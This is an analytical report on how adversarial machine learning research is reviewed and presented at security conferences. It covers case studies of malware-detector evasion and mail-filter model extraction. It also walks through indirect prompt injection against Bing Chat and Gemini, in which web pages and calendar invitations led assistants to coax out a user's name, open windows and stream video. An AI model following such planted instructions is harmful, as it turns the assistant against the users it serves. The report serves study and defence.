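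The 2026 programme announcement gives the number of briefings but not the number of proposals, so it doesn't show how selective the board was. Semgrep found that 29 of Black Hat's 2026 speakers, or 12.2%, had also spoken in 2025. Some of the others may have spoken in earlier years, so this gives only a little evidence about whether the board keeps choosing the same people.

The call for the 2026 American event closed on 20 March, about four and a half months before the briefings, and the European schedule leaves almost the same gap. Commercial AI products may change several times between the proposal and the talk. Someone who discovers an attack in May has missed the main way onto that August's programme, although Black Hat says its review process gives attendees "advance intelligence on threats before they become widespread".

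Keynotes can cover much more recent events. In August 2026, two OpenAI employees gave a keynote on their investigation of an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's own agents had carried out only weeks earlier. It can't have been selected through the call for submissions, which closed in March. Black Hat can therefore respond quickly to a prominent incident, though a researcher with an unknown attack and no famous employer would probably find it harder to get a late place.

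### Disclosure and demonstrations

If a talk reveals a new vulnerability, the applicant must describe the flaw, the systems it affects and its likely impact. Black Hat also asks whether and when the applicant told the vendor, and whether a patch is available. It says it "strongly supports coordinated disclosure", which means telling a product's maker about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before making the flaw public. The guide has no rule that a patch must exist before the talk. Applicants can ask Black Hat to delay publishing their abstract, which may matter if the title alone would show attackers where to look.

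Telling a company that its product is broken can lead to legal trouble, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, sends lawyers to Black Hat. In 2026 it offered help to anyone with legal concerns about an upcoming talk or sensitive research.

Applicants must also say whether they plan a demonstration. It's optional, but those who plan one must explain what the audience will see "that proves your findings hold up". Black Hat wants the demonstration to show the flaw itself, and it sends talks about tools to Arsenal.

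How much a demonstration proves depends on the claim. If a speaker claims that a stranger's e-mail can make a commercial assistant leak files, one success is enough to prove it. It shows that the attack works on a real product with its filters and permissions in place, which many academic experiments don't show. But language models may respond differently to the same text each time, so one success is little evidence of how often the attack works.

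Suppose that an injected instruction succeeds in 10% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is about 65% for 10 attempts and 96% for 30. A speaker who spends an afternoon recording attempts will almost certainly have a convincing video by the end of it. If the speaker instead makes a single attempt live on stage, it will fail nine times out of ten. A live demonstration is therefore better evidence of a reliable attack than a recording, provided that the speaker didn't quietly choose unusually favourable settings.

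A demonstration is much weaker evidence for a defence than for an attack. If 1% of attacks get past a filter, it still has about a 90% chance of stopping all ten attacks in a demonstration (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The speaker also picks those attacks. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect against fixed collections of attacks. Practitioners can reasonably treat a good attack demonstration as a warning, but a demonstration alone isn't enough reason to buy a defence.

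### How academic review differs

In 2026 Black Hat described its briefings as "peer-reviewed", a term that means something different at an academic conference. Academic reviewers read a complete paper with its methods, measurements and comparisons, and the paper normally becomes part of a permanent public record. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) work this way. So do the more specialised SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning where Apruzzese and colleagues presented their study of real attackers, and the AISec workshop, which is smaller and narrower.

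USENIX held its 2026 symposium in Baltimore from 12 to 14 August, a week after Black Hat. The symposium is intended for researchers, practitioners and system programmers, and gives authors separate instructions on ethics and on submitting machine-learning work. In 2026 it stopped allowing major revisions. An accepted paper now gets at most two weeks of shepherding, in which a reviewer supervises the final corrections. A paper that needs another month of experiments will therefore probably be rejected, while a Black Hat speaker with an accepted outline can keep working for months.

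| | Black Hat briefing | Academic paper |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | Abstract, outline, novelty and speakers | The complete paper |
| Comparison with existing methods | A written account of earlier work | Usually measurements against a baseline |
| Repeating the work | Links to code or a paper are optional | Methods in the paper, often with code |
| Lasting record | A video, plus slides if the speaker provides them | The paper |
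| Main audience | Practitioners and security managers | Mostly researchers |

A baseline is the result of an existing method on the same test, and it often determines whether a new result is interesting. A new attack that succeeds 80% of the time is less impressive if an older one succeeds 85% of the time. Black Hat applicants must explain how their work differs from earlier research, but the guide doesn't require them to measure it against that research. An attack on a product nobody has broken before may have no baseline.

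In its instructions for the 2026 Asian conference, Black Hat says it will publish slides, white papers and tools only if the speaker provides them. An engineer who missed the talk and wants to check whether a product is still vulnerable may need the attack's exact wording and settings, which a video can easily leave out.

Academic review also has serious gaps. Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments, and many of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined came without source code or any estimate of what an attack costs. ICLR reviewers read complete papers on the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later broke, but missed the problem and accepted them.

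A careful academic reviewer is more likely than Black Hat's board to notice that an attack was tested too few times or without a baseline. The board is more likely to ask who runs the affected product, what they could do about the attack and whether the vendor knows about it. Neither can easily catch a result that holds only under the conditions the researchers happened to choose. Black Hat's emphasis on takeaways and demonstrations probably also puts researchers at a disadvantage if their main finding is that a feared attack usually fails.

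The board chooses talks from their abstracts, which Semgrep calls pitches, and the talks themselves may be more cautious. Semgrep analysed the transcripts of 556 talks from the three Las Vegas conferences in 2025 and found that the average tone at each was sceptical. It concluded that speakers left their doubts out of the abstract but admitted on stage what had and hadn't worked. Counting sceptical words is a crude method, but the finding is a good reason not to judge a briefing by its abstract.

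According to Shostack + Friends Blog, academic committees often don't treat a Black Hat talk as a publication, so researchers can still submit a paper on the same work. They should check with the academic venue first and tell Black Hat about the plan. They can then show practitioners a flaw in a real product in August and later publish the measurements that a 40-minute talk leaves out.

### Other conferences, and who can afford them

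Black Hat takes place in Las Vegas the same week as two much cheaper conferences. Semgrep collected 2026 pass prices and checked what had happened to the 2025 talks.

| Conference | Pass in 2026 | Talks of 2025 on video | When the public could watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat (briefings) | $2,495–3,399 | 101 of 110 | After about seven months |
| DEF CON | $520–600 | About a third of the programme | At varying times |
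| BSidesLV | $110 | 121 of 124 eligible talks | In December, after about four months |

A Black Hat briefings pass costs 23 to 31 times as much as a BSidesLV pass. Semgrep thinks this changes the audience, because companies that pay for Black Hat expect a return when their staff get back to the office. Semgrep associates Black Hat with security leaders, BSidesLV with working professionals and DEF CON with enthusiasts. These descriptions are rough, and some people attend more than one of the conferences.

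People with a Black Hat pass can watch the recordings early, but everyone else has to wait until about March, when the call for submissions to the next conference is about to close. A student who relies on the free videos would therefore have little time to build on last year's research before submitting their own.

DEF CON is far bigger than Black Hat. In 2025 it had 874 sessions over four days, spread across 61 tracks and "villages", which are areas devoted to one subject. The AI Village is the obvious place for adversarial machine learning, but other villages also cover AI, for example in bug hunting and attack detection. Even someone attending nonstop, day and night, could have seen only about a tenth of the sessions. Two-thirds of the programme never became available afterwards, so much of what people learn there has to spread through the speakers and the audience.

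The three events mostly have different speakers. Of the 1,480 people who spoke at one or more of them in 2026, only 80 gave more than one talk. A researcher whom Black Hat turns down can still present at another event the same week, and may well reach people who cannot afford a Black Hat pass.

Two smaller conferences focus on AI. CAMLIS, the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security, brings together people who use machine learning in security work. [un]prompted, a conference for AI security practitioners, began in 2026 with 55 talks over two days. *[un]prompted 2026*, an online summary of the talks, lists speakers from Google, OpenAI, Stripe and other companies that build or use AI systems. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote many of the studies that broke published defences, also spoke there, so academic and practitioner research on AI overlap more than their review processes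 suggest.

Gadi Evron opened [un]prompted with a talk called "Research conferences aren't effective". He argued that most security conferences are bad at creating the informal connections between peers that matter most. If he is right, filming more talks or releasing them sooner won't solve the problem, because two engineers struggling with the same product won't meet by watching a recording.

Semgrep partly supports the complaint, calling the three Las Vegas conferences "infotainment at its finest" and saying there is far too much of it. But it also quotes a veteran attendee who says he goes every year because a single conversation will save him ten times the cost by getting him to a solution sooner. Based on Black Hat's briefing prices alone, without travel, he would save roughly $25,000 to $34,000.

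One veteran's satisfaction doesn't refute Evron, because someone who has attended for years already knows whom to talk to, while a newcomer may spend two days in lecture rooms and meet nobody. Arsenal avoids part of the problem by letting visitors meet the people who wrote the tools, and a two-stage conference may make it easier to run into the same person twice.

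## Attacks on classifiers at security conferences, 2017 to 2022

Security conferences featured attacks on classifiers well before attacks on chatbots. In the 2015 Black Hat talk *Defeating Machine Learning*, the speakers promised to defeat machine-learning defences that companies commonly used, and complained that vendors rarely discussed the drawbacks. The best-known cases followed between 2017 and 2020. The figures describe products and test models as they were at the time.

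### Evading a malware detector at Black Hat USA 2017

On 27 July 2017 Hyrum Anderson, then at the security company Endgame, gave a 25-minute talk on getting malware past a static machine-learning detector, which examines files without running them. The talk's white paper, *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017), assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's features, design or parameters. The attacker can submit any file but learns only whether the detector flags it. The attacker must alter the malware so that it evades the detector but still runs and does its damage.

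An altered program must still work, which rules out the methods of image research. In the slides for *Bot vs. Bot*, Anderson (2017) pointed out that a photograph of a bus is still a photograph after slight changes to its pixels. A Windows program consists of instructions and tables that refer to one another, so changing a few bytes can break it. The gradient may show which features to change, but there may be no working program with the changed features.

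Some earlier researchers had not produced working malware. Anderson and colleagues describe an attack on an Android malware detector that succeeded 50% to 84% of the time, but the researchers altered only lists of app features and did not build the apps. Xu and colleagues, however, had produced working PDF malware, running each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check whether it still behaved as intended. Altered versions of all 500 starting files evaded one detector, but the search took about a week and relied on the detector's scores.

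Anderson's group tried to avoid the sandbox. They listed changes that should not affect a program's behaviour, such as adding data it never uses, and trained software to choose among them. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Anderson compared the software to a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout.

Each game starts with one malicious file. The learning program receives 2,350 numbers that summarise the file and picks a change, and the detector then judges the result. If the file gets through, the program earns 10 points and the game ends. Otherwise it earns nothing and tries another change, up to a limit of 20. Since several changes may be necessary before any reward arrives, the program has to estimate what each one is worth in the long run:

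Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the summary of the file, a is the change, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from this turn onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a change that leads to evasion two turns later is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 points, so the program learns to make changes that prepare for a later evasion. It usually picks changes with a high Q but sometimes tries others in case they are better.

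### How much the automation achieved

After training, the program got 16% of 200 unfamiliar malicious files past the detector. Random changes succeeded 13% of the time. The difference of 3 percentage points is about six files, and the standard error of the 16% figure alone is about 2.6 points, so the result is weak evidence that the training helped.

Anderson and colleagues called the results "modest" and the detector, trained on 100,000 files, a "toy model". For convenience, they had let the learning program see the same features as the detector, which they expected to make the results look better than a real attacker's. A version that also received the detector's score succeeded only 14% of the time, despite having more information. They suspected that it had chosen changes that improved the score slightly right away over changes that would have helped later.

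Anderson (2017) made a stronger claim in the conference abstract, *Bot vs. Bot for Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, promising altered malware with "a good chance of evading" the detector. That was a generous description of a success rate of about one in six. A preview in Dark Reading, *Using AI to Break Detection Models*, quoted him as saying that all machine-learning models have blind spots. But the slides included the success rate for random changes, so the audience could see how little the training had added. Even a low rate may be enough for a criminal who has many files and needs only one to get through.

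The group also uploaded 20 altered files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. The median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 31 to 18 out of 63. The group acknowledged in its white paper that these engines aren't the vendors' complete products, but the result suggested that changes found against a simple model might also work against commercial ones.

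No vendor had to respond, because the target was a demonstration model. Anderson advised defenders to attack their own models, limit outsiders' access to them and avoid revealing the models' scores. He also reported that retraining the detector on altered ransomware cut the evasion rate for new ransomware from 12% to 8%.

Six months later, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger detector and a limit of ten changes per file (*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

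| Malware | Evasion after training | Evasion with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| General collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a family of malware | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, a family of adware | 19% | 18% |

The trained program did better than random changes on all four collections, but never by more than three percentage points. Random changes were also about as good at reducing detections on VirusTotal. For the general collection, the median number of engines that detected a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 with the trained program and to 16 with random changes. The drop reported at Black Hat therefore probably had little to do with the training.

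When the group ran ten of the evasive files, only eight worked properly. Malware authors often break the rules of the file format on purpose, so a change that is harmless in an ordinary program can stop malware from working. If only 80% of all the evasive files worked, the true success rate for the general collection would be about 19% instead of 24%, but ten files are too few for a reliable correction.

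The improvement from retraining was also less certain than it looked. The software that altered the files left recognisable traces in them, so the retrained detector may have learned to spot those traces rather than malware. Anderson and colleagues warned other researchers about this.

They also reported that, at the chosen threshold, the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files and caught about 90% of malicious ones. About one malicious file in ten therefore got through without any attack, and for some types of malware the attack added about as many again. A vendor could catch more malicious files by lowering the threshold, but this would also flag more harmless files, which customers have in far greater numbers. On a network with 100,000 harmless files, a 1% error rate already means 1,000 false alarms.

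### The Cylance bypass

Two years after Anderson's talk, researchers attacked a commercial malware detector with far more success. On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber published a blog post about the antivirus product made by Cylance, which BlackBerry owned. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers trick AI-based antivirus into accepting malicious files*, the news site Motherboard reported the finding first. It was already public through the blog and the press when Skylight presented it at a conference, BSides Sydney, on 7 September.

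The goal was again evasion, but the access was very different. Ashkenazy and Zini had the product on their own computer, where they could test files without limit, see scores and take the software apart. They began as outsiders and ended with something close to white-box knowledge, which Kerckhoffs argued designers should expect attackers to gain. In Skylight Cyber's post *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), they described themselves as "not AI experts". Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity, for its article *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the analysis, the attack and the post had taken about a week.

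The researchers found that Cylance's model gave too much weight to certain features of legitimate software. Adding those features to malware made it look less risky to the model. The malicious part didn't have to be rewritten, so the attack largely avoided breaking the program. It worked on all ten of the most common malware families of May 2019 and on 340 of a larger set of 384 files (88.54%). In Cylance's own tests, it succeeded 50% of the time.

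Skylight's rate was several times Anderson's, but the detectors, files and attackers all differed, so this doesn't show that Cylance's detector was worse than the toy model. Skylight could look inside the model for one large weakness, while Anderson's program had to learn from yes-or-no answers. A test limited to such answers might have missed the weakness.

Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing. Ashkenazy said that he and Zini regarded the finding as a "passive bypass", not a software vulnerability, and that their real subject was the belief in AI as a "silver bullet". They chose Cylance because it relied almost entirely on AI, was well known and was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the publication "completely irresponsible" but accepted that the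 finding was real.

Cylance called the bypass a vulnerability but denied that it was universal. By 21 July it had a patch, which added checks for tampering, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight reported that the home edition was still vulnerable and said it couldn't verify the fix to the business edition. It nevertheless released further details of the attack the same day.

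The CERT Coordination Center, a US group that publishes warnings about software flaws, doubted that the patch had solved the underlying problem. In its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to deceive the classifier. They based this judgment on the success of attacks on image recognition and said they knew of no public evidence on whether file structure made deception harder. Anderson's broken programs were a small piece of such evidence. Spring and Householder recommended using other kinds of detection alongside machine learning, as Skylight had.

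Their notice lists no CVE number for the flaw. CVE is a public catalogue that gives known software flaws a common identifier, so people can tell whether they are discussing the same one.

### Proof Pudding

On the day of Skylight's talk in Sydney, Nick Landers and Will Pearce of Silent Break Security presented an attack on a commercial mail filter at DerbyCon, an American security conference. In their abstract, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), they promised to show how security testers could use machine learning but didn't name the filter's maker. They named Proofpoint in the accompanying code, known as Proof Pudding. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes the code as a way to attack the company's scoring system by collecting scored e-mails and building a copy of the model.

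The attack on Proofpoint's e-mail filter uses model extraction, which means copying the model, as a step towards evasion. The attacker needs the scores that the filter wrote into e-mail headers, but doesn't need access to Proofpoint's computers or training data. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that an attacker could use the copy to write e-mails that "receive preferable scores", but it doesn't estimate how many malicious e-mails would arrive.

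Proofpoint answered that question only indirectly. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company said that the copied score was an intermediate one, which the product didn't use directly to block spam. The affected engine handled spam but not viruses or malware, and most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy might soon be out of date. These are reasonable objections to assuming that an e-mail with a good score would be delivered, though the company gave no test results either.

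Proofpoint's main advice was to check recipient addresses earlier, so that scores didn't reach outsiders in returned e-mails. If a customer's system accepted an e-mail for a nonexistent address, a later system could return it to the sender with the score in the header. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Neither change makes the model harder to fool, but both follow Anderson's 2017 advice to avoid exposing scores.

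Unlike the Cylance bypass, this attack received a CVE number. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, reserved and published the number on 30 March 2020, almost seven months after the talk, according to its record *CVE-2019-20634*. NIST's entry now links to a case study in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which succeeded the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix.

The flaw's rating in the record is 3.7 out of 10, or low. The rating reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity, so it covers the leaked information but not the malicious e-mail that might follow. An attack that got most tested malware past a commercial product had no CVE number. Presence in the CVE catalogue was therefore a poor guide to the relative importance of the two attacks.

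### Muffins, chihuahuas and deployed systems

At Black Hat USA 2020, Ariel Herbert-Voss, a researcher at OpenAI and co-founder of the AI Village at DEF CON, criticised the field's priorities. In the abstract for her talk, *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Herbert-Voss, 2020), she wrote that hype had reduced the discussion to "gradient-based comparisons of blueberry muffins and chihuahuas", a reference to a popular set of pictures in which the dogs' faces look like the muffins. She argued that such examples misrepresented the attacks companies faced and led to poor advice on defence.

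She contrasted attacking an algorithm with attacking the system around it. A year earlier at DEF CON, Herbert-Voss (2019), in *Don't Red-Team AI Like a Chump*, had used face detection and self-driving cars to argue that the usual threat model fails in realistic settings. She recommended making the data processing pipeline, the steps data passes through before reaching the model, the main target. A researcher with a face recogniser on a laptop can change any pixel in a picture, but somebody standing in front of a real camera controls only their face and what they wear. The lighting and the software that crops the picture may then undo a carefully calculated change. But that person may find it easier to get in through whoever adds new faces to the database.

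| | Academic setting | Deployment setting |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The algorithm | The data pipeline and the system around the model |
| Typical example | An altered picture | Manipulated data for a mail filter or trading program |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful result for the operator or a user |

Researchers at Microsoft made a similar complaint in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues said that the vast majority of academic work studied standalone neural networks, and they used their own evaluation of a widely deployed product to discuss the rest of the system around the model.

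At Black Hat, Herbert-Voss drew her examples from recommendation engines, trading platforms and e-mail filtering, as well as face recognition and malware detection. According to a report by the software security company Veracode, she divided the attacks into bad inputs and model leakage, skipping theoretical methods that "don't really work in real life". The Cylance bypass would count as a bad input and Proof Pudding as model leakage. Her scheme is much simpler than NIST's and easier to remember in a lecture, but its bad inputs category seems to include both evasion and poisoning, which need different defences.

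She devoted most of the talk to defences. Class Central's chapter list for *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning* includes block lists, multiple signals and raw statistics. In slides for a professional association that same August, Kudelski Security (2020) told practitioners to restrict their data sources, limit retraining, hide raw statistics and check results against several sources. The slides also referred them to her talk.

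Following the advice to hide raw statistics would have removed the scores that Landers and Pearce needed, but it wouldn't have stopped Anderson's program, which used only yes-or-no answers, or Skylight, which had the model itself. Checking several signals might have helped against all three attacks, because an attacker who fooled the model would still have had to get past something else. However, a list of precautions doesn't show how much protection each one adds, and academic papers were more useful for questions of that kind.

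### What practitioners heard and what they missed

A vendor finds it hard to ignore a talk with a named product, a working demonstration and a consequence that customers can see. The Cylance bypass had all three, and a patch followed within three days of the blog post. Anderson gave a demonstration but named no product, so no vendor had to fix anything. Landers and Pearce demonstrated an attack on a named product, but it only improved an intermediate score, which Proofpoint could plausibly call minor.

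These ingredients seem to matter more for getting a response than for being accepted by a conference. Black Hat accepted Anderson's talk, which used a toy model, and Herbert-Voss's survey of attacks, while the two attacks on commercial products appeared elsewhere. But a few famous cases can't establish a general rule, because attacks without a striking demonstration are less likely to become famous.

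The talks addressed some practical concerns that academic work often left out. Anderson insisted on a program that could run, and Herbert-Voss asked her audience to consider the whole system. Anderson later asked academics for similar realism in Apruzzese and colleagues' study of real attackers, which he co-wrote.

Skylight's post gives no baseline success rate for adding arbitrary material to the same malware. Random changes had worked almost as well as trained ones in Anderson's experiments, so this baseline would have shown how much Skylight's attack depended on the particular weakness in Cylance's model. Cylance's description of its patch also gives no figure for how many harmless files the repaired detector would flag, although a vendor can easily stop an attack by accepting more false alarms.

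Conferences also covered defences. Black Hat's *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) described how attackers had tried to poison the malware classifier at the speakers' own company by sending fake telemetry, the data that installed software reports to its maker. The speakers had 50 minutes to discuss solutions, twice as long as Anderson had for his attack. But practitioners seldom saw a defence tested against an attacker who knew about it. Anderson measured his improvement from 12% to 8% by reusing the old attack on the retrained detector, so the result could have overstated the protection even without the telltale traces in the files.

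The famous cases also came mostly from malware detection and mail filtering, where companies already expected attackers. Exceptions included *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020), a Black Hat Asia talk about image classifiers sold as online services. But in 2021 Anderson said that models outside full-scale security products received "scant security consideration". The owners of those models probably had the most to learn from the talks but may have been the least likely to attend a security conference.

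## Attacks on language models and agents at Black Hat, 2023 to 2026

Until 2022, speakers mostly used adversarial machine learning to attack malware detectors and mail filters. After ChatGPT's release that November, companies began connecting language models to search engines, mailboxes and code editors, which gave speakers many more products to attack. Malicious Life, a computer security podcast, counted 16 talks on AI in the two days of briefings at Black Hat USA 2023. One covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads for someone else.

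### Indirect prompt injection, from preprint to stage

Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and four colleagues published this work in several forms during 2023. According to QData's reading notes, the preprint first appeared on 23 February and was revised on 5 May. The Black Hat talk followed in August, and the paper appeared at the AISec workshop that autumn. Both the evidence and the conclusions became stronger between the first preprint and the workshop paper.

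| Version | What the researchers drew on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| February preprint | Tests in their own setup | Products built on language models may be vulnerable |
| May revision | Mock applications, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot | The attacks are practical, and effective mitigations are lacking |
| August talk | The same, plus examples from ChatGPT and Google's Bard | No mitigation is possible |

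Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) admitted in the slides for their talk, *Compromising LLMs*, that the attacks had been "speculative" at the time of the preprint, because they had built their mock applications before products such as Bing Chat existed. The main application was a chat program that could search the web, read and send e-mail, look up addresses and store notes. None of these tools touched a real system, because the researchers had prepared all the search results and messages themselves. They also set the model to choose its most likely answer every time, which makes an experiment easier to repeat but gives little idea of how often the attack would work in a product whose answers vary.

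By May 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues had tested a real target, Bing Chat. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), they reached it through the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which let the model read whatever page the user had open. The attacker only needed to control the text of that page. In one test, the goal was to find out the real name of a journalist, played by a researcher. The injected text told the model to be persuasive and avoid suspicion, but not how to do so. After a question about the weather, Bing Chat asked what the user did for a living, then whether they wrote under their own name. It ended by urging them to follow a link that would have passed the name to the attacker.

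This shows that the model would follow the attacker's instructions, but not that a real journalist would be fooled, since the researchers played both the attacker and the journalist. They also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed in a jailbreak but followed similar text from a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered users' messages but not the web pages the model read.

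Other results were weaker. Greshake's group could influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, by placing text in a software package, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and shrank considerably in larger programs. The group demonstrated several of the most alarming attacks only on the mock application. These included a worm that spread by e-mail and an instruction that remained in the model's stored notes and took over a later session.

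The talk seemed less careful than the paper. According to the slides, "all attacks worked on e.g. Bing as predicted", although the worm in the paper had spread only between mock mail programs. The abstract, which the security company Thinkst reproduces in its catalogue entry *Compromising LLMs* (2023), promised a "whole new generation of malware" running inside language models. But the talk covered more products than the paper's experiments. It included attacks by another researcher, Johann Rehberger, on a ChatGPT plugin and Bard, and a way to leak data from a conversation without the user clicking anything.

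The researchers had informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security once they realised that the attacks worked on real products. But they told their audience, "There is no mitigation, and there can be no mitigation." The slides don't prove this, and they also list sandboxing among the possible approaches. It would be more defensible to say that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model ignores injected instructions, though designers can limit what happens when it follows them. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues later ran against 12 defences fit this narrower claim well, but they don't prove that no defence can work.

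AISec published the work as a 12-page paper under the same title as the revised preprint. The white paper that had accompanied the Black Hat talk was the preprint itself, as Willison (2023) pointed out in a post also called *Compromising LLMs*. The audience could therefore check which claims made on stage rested on Bing Chat and which on a mock application.

### An invitation to Google's assistant

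In 2024 Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, presented attacks on Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's files and e-mail. Attackers could now aim to steal secrets that the assistant itself could retrieve. Bing Chat mostly read public web pages, so Greshake's group had to coax secrets out of the user. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) lists Zenity's Black Hat research among the demonstrations of "infostealers", prompts that extract data from the documents an application looks up for its model.

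Nassi, Cohen and Yair presented their own attacks on Google's Gemini assistant at Black Hat in 2025. The attacks targeted its web and phone versions and its use within Google Assistant. The attacker had to know the victim's e-mail address and send a calendar invitation, an e-mail or a shared document. When the victim asked an everyday question about their schedule or inbox, the assistant read the attacker's text along with the other content. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

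Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from hijacking another. A main model plans the work and gives tasks to separate agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home appliances. Only the main model can start an agent, and the agents can't see each other's context. But each agent returns its results to the main model, so a stranger's instruction in an event's title could travel from the calendar agent to the main model, which then used the home agent to carry it out.

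In demonstrations, Nassi and colleagues got the assistant to open a window and turn on a boiler. On Android phones, they also got it to start other applications, including Zoom, which streamed video of the user in a call. Zoom already had permission to use the camera, so these attacks reached beyond Google's own agents.

They rated 14 scenarios by combining the harm to the user with the ease of the attack, using a method adapted from a car cybersecurity standard. They then estimated the risk that would remain if a company installed all the main defences they recommend.

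| Scenario | Risk without the defences | Risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing e-mails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Reading out abuse, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
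| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rate high or worse, but Nassi and colleagues report 73%. They may have counted the video attack twice, since they demonstrated it through both an invitation and an e-mail, and 11 out of 15 is 73%. They didn't demonstrate every scenario in the paper. For disinformation they rely on earlier work by Rehberger, and they describe the worm as something attackers could build.

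### How much the ratings prove

The ease of an attack is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user cooperation it requires. Higher scores mean that the attack is easier. The attacker in most scenarios needs a laptop (3), a computing degree's worth of skill (2), no special moment (3), the victim's address (2), less than a day (3) and an ordinary question from the victim (2):

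(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Any score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely", and this score is close to that threshold. If any of the six scores were a point lower, the attacks would be rated "likely", but the same ten scenarios would still rate high or worse.

"Very likely" is a misleading name, however, because the average measures how little an attacker needs. It leaves out how often the assistant obeys, how many people would try the attack, and whether the invitation gets into the victim's calendar. Nassi and colleagues don't report how many attempts each demonstration took. Whether the invitation gets in depends on a setting, since some users accept invitations from everyone and others only from known senders. Nassi and colleagues reasonably answer that most people probably never change the default, and that a jealous spouse or a hostile colleague is a known sender anyway.

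The estimate of the remaining risk is much shakier. Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker facing all the defences would need a cluster of specialised processors (1), a doctorate's worth of expertise in AI (1), inside knowledge of the product (0) and months of work (0), while opportunity (3) and user cooperation (2) stay the same:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This is just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If the attacker needed a single server with a graphics processor instead of a cluster, the average would rise to 1.33. All six scenarios rated medium in the table would then return to high.

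There is some reason to expect that. One of the recommended defences runs the assistant with and without the outside content and compares the results. This defence resembles MELON, which Nasr and colleagues usually beat even without explicit knowledge of how it worked. Contestants in the same study did well with handmade attacks, which don't require a computing cluster. Nassi's defences might well do better in combination, but nobody had tested them together when the scores were assigned.

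Google received the findings on 22 February 2025 and asked for 90 days to address them. Its eventual response included asking users more often for confirmation before sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and using classifiers to look for injected instructions. In the statement that Nassi and colleagues print in their paper, Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations, but it gives no success rates. It also calls the techniques "theoretical", although they had worked on its own product.

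A request for confirmation helps only if the user reads it. Nassi and colleagues exclude another defence, a countdown with a cancel button, from their estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. That objection at least partly applies to confirmations too, though a user who does nothing is safer with a confirmation than with a countdown.

### Why papers and talks came closer together

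Nassi and colleagues wanted their work to change opinions about language models, as security research had changed opinions about cars. Two academic papers on car security appeared in 2010 and 2011, and Charlie Miller described the remote attack on an unaltered Jeep Cherokee at Black Hat in 2015. Indirect prompt injection went from academic preprint to Black Hat in less than six months. Nassi's team published its paper in the same month as its talk.

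One reason is that the attacks require only ordinary access. To take over a car, a researcher needed a car and the skill to take its electronics apart, and a white-box attack on a classifier required the model, but anyone can send an invitation. Greshake and colleagues observed that prompt injection needs less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and hardly any knowledge of the model. Academics also can't easily dismiss an attack that assumes ordinary access as unrealistic, and practitioners recognise that it could happen to their own staff.

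The products were also easier to study, because a university team could open an account with a commercial assistant and test the version that customers used. Earlier academics who worked on their own models had to argue that their results would apply to a product, and often the results did not.

The results are also easy to explain to people outside the field, who can understand that a stranger's invitation opened a window without knowing what a loss function is. The notice *ChatGPT, Other Generative AI Apps Prone to Compromise, Manipulation*, from the security research site SoS-VO, explained the 2023 talk with the examples of job applicants who get past CV-screening software and a news bot that presents only one point of view. The small gain over random changes in Anderson's first experiment would be hard to explain so briefly.

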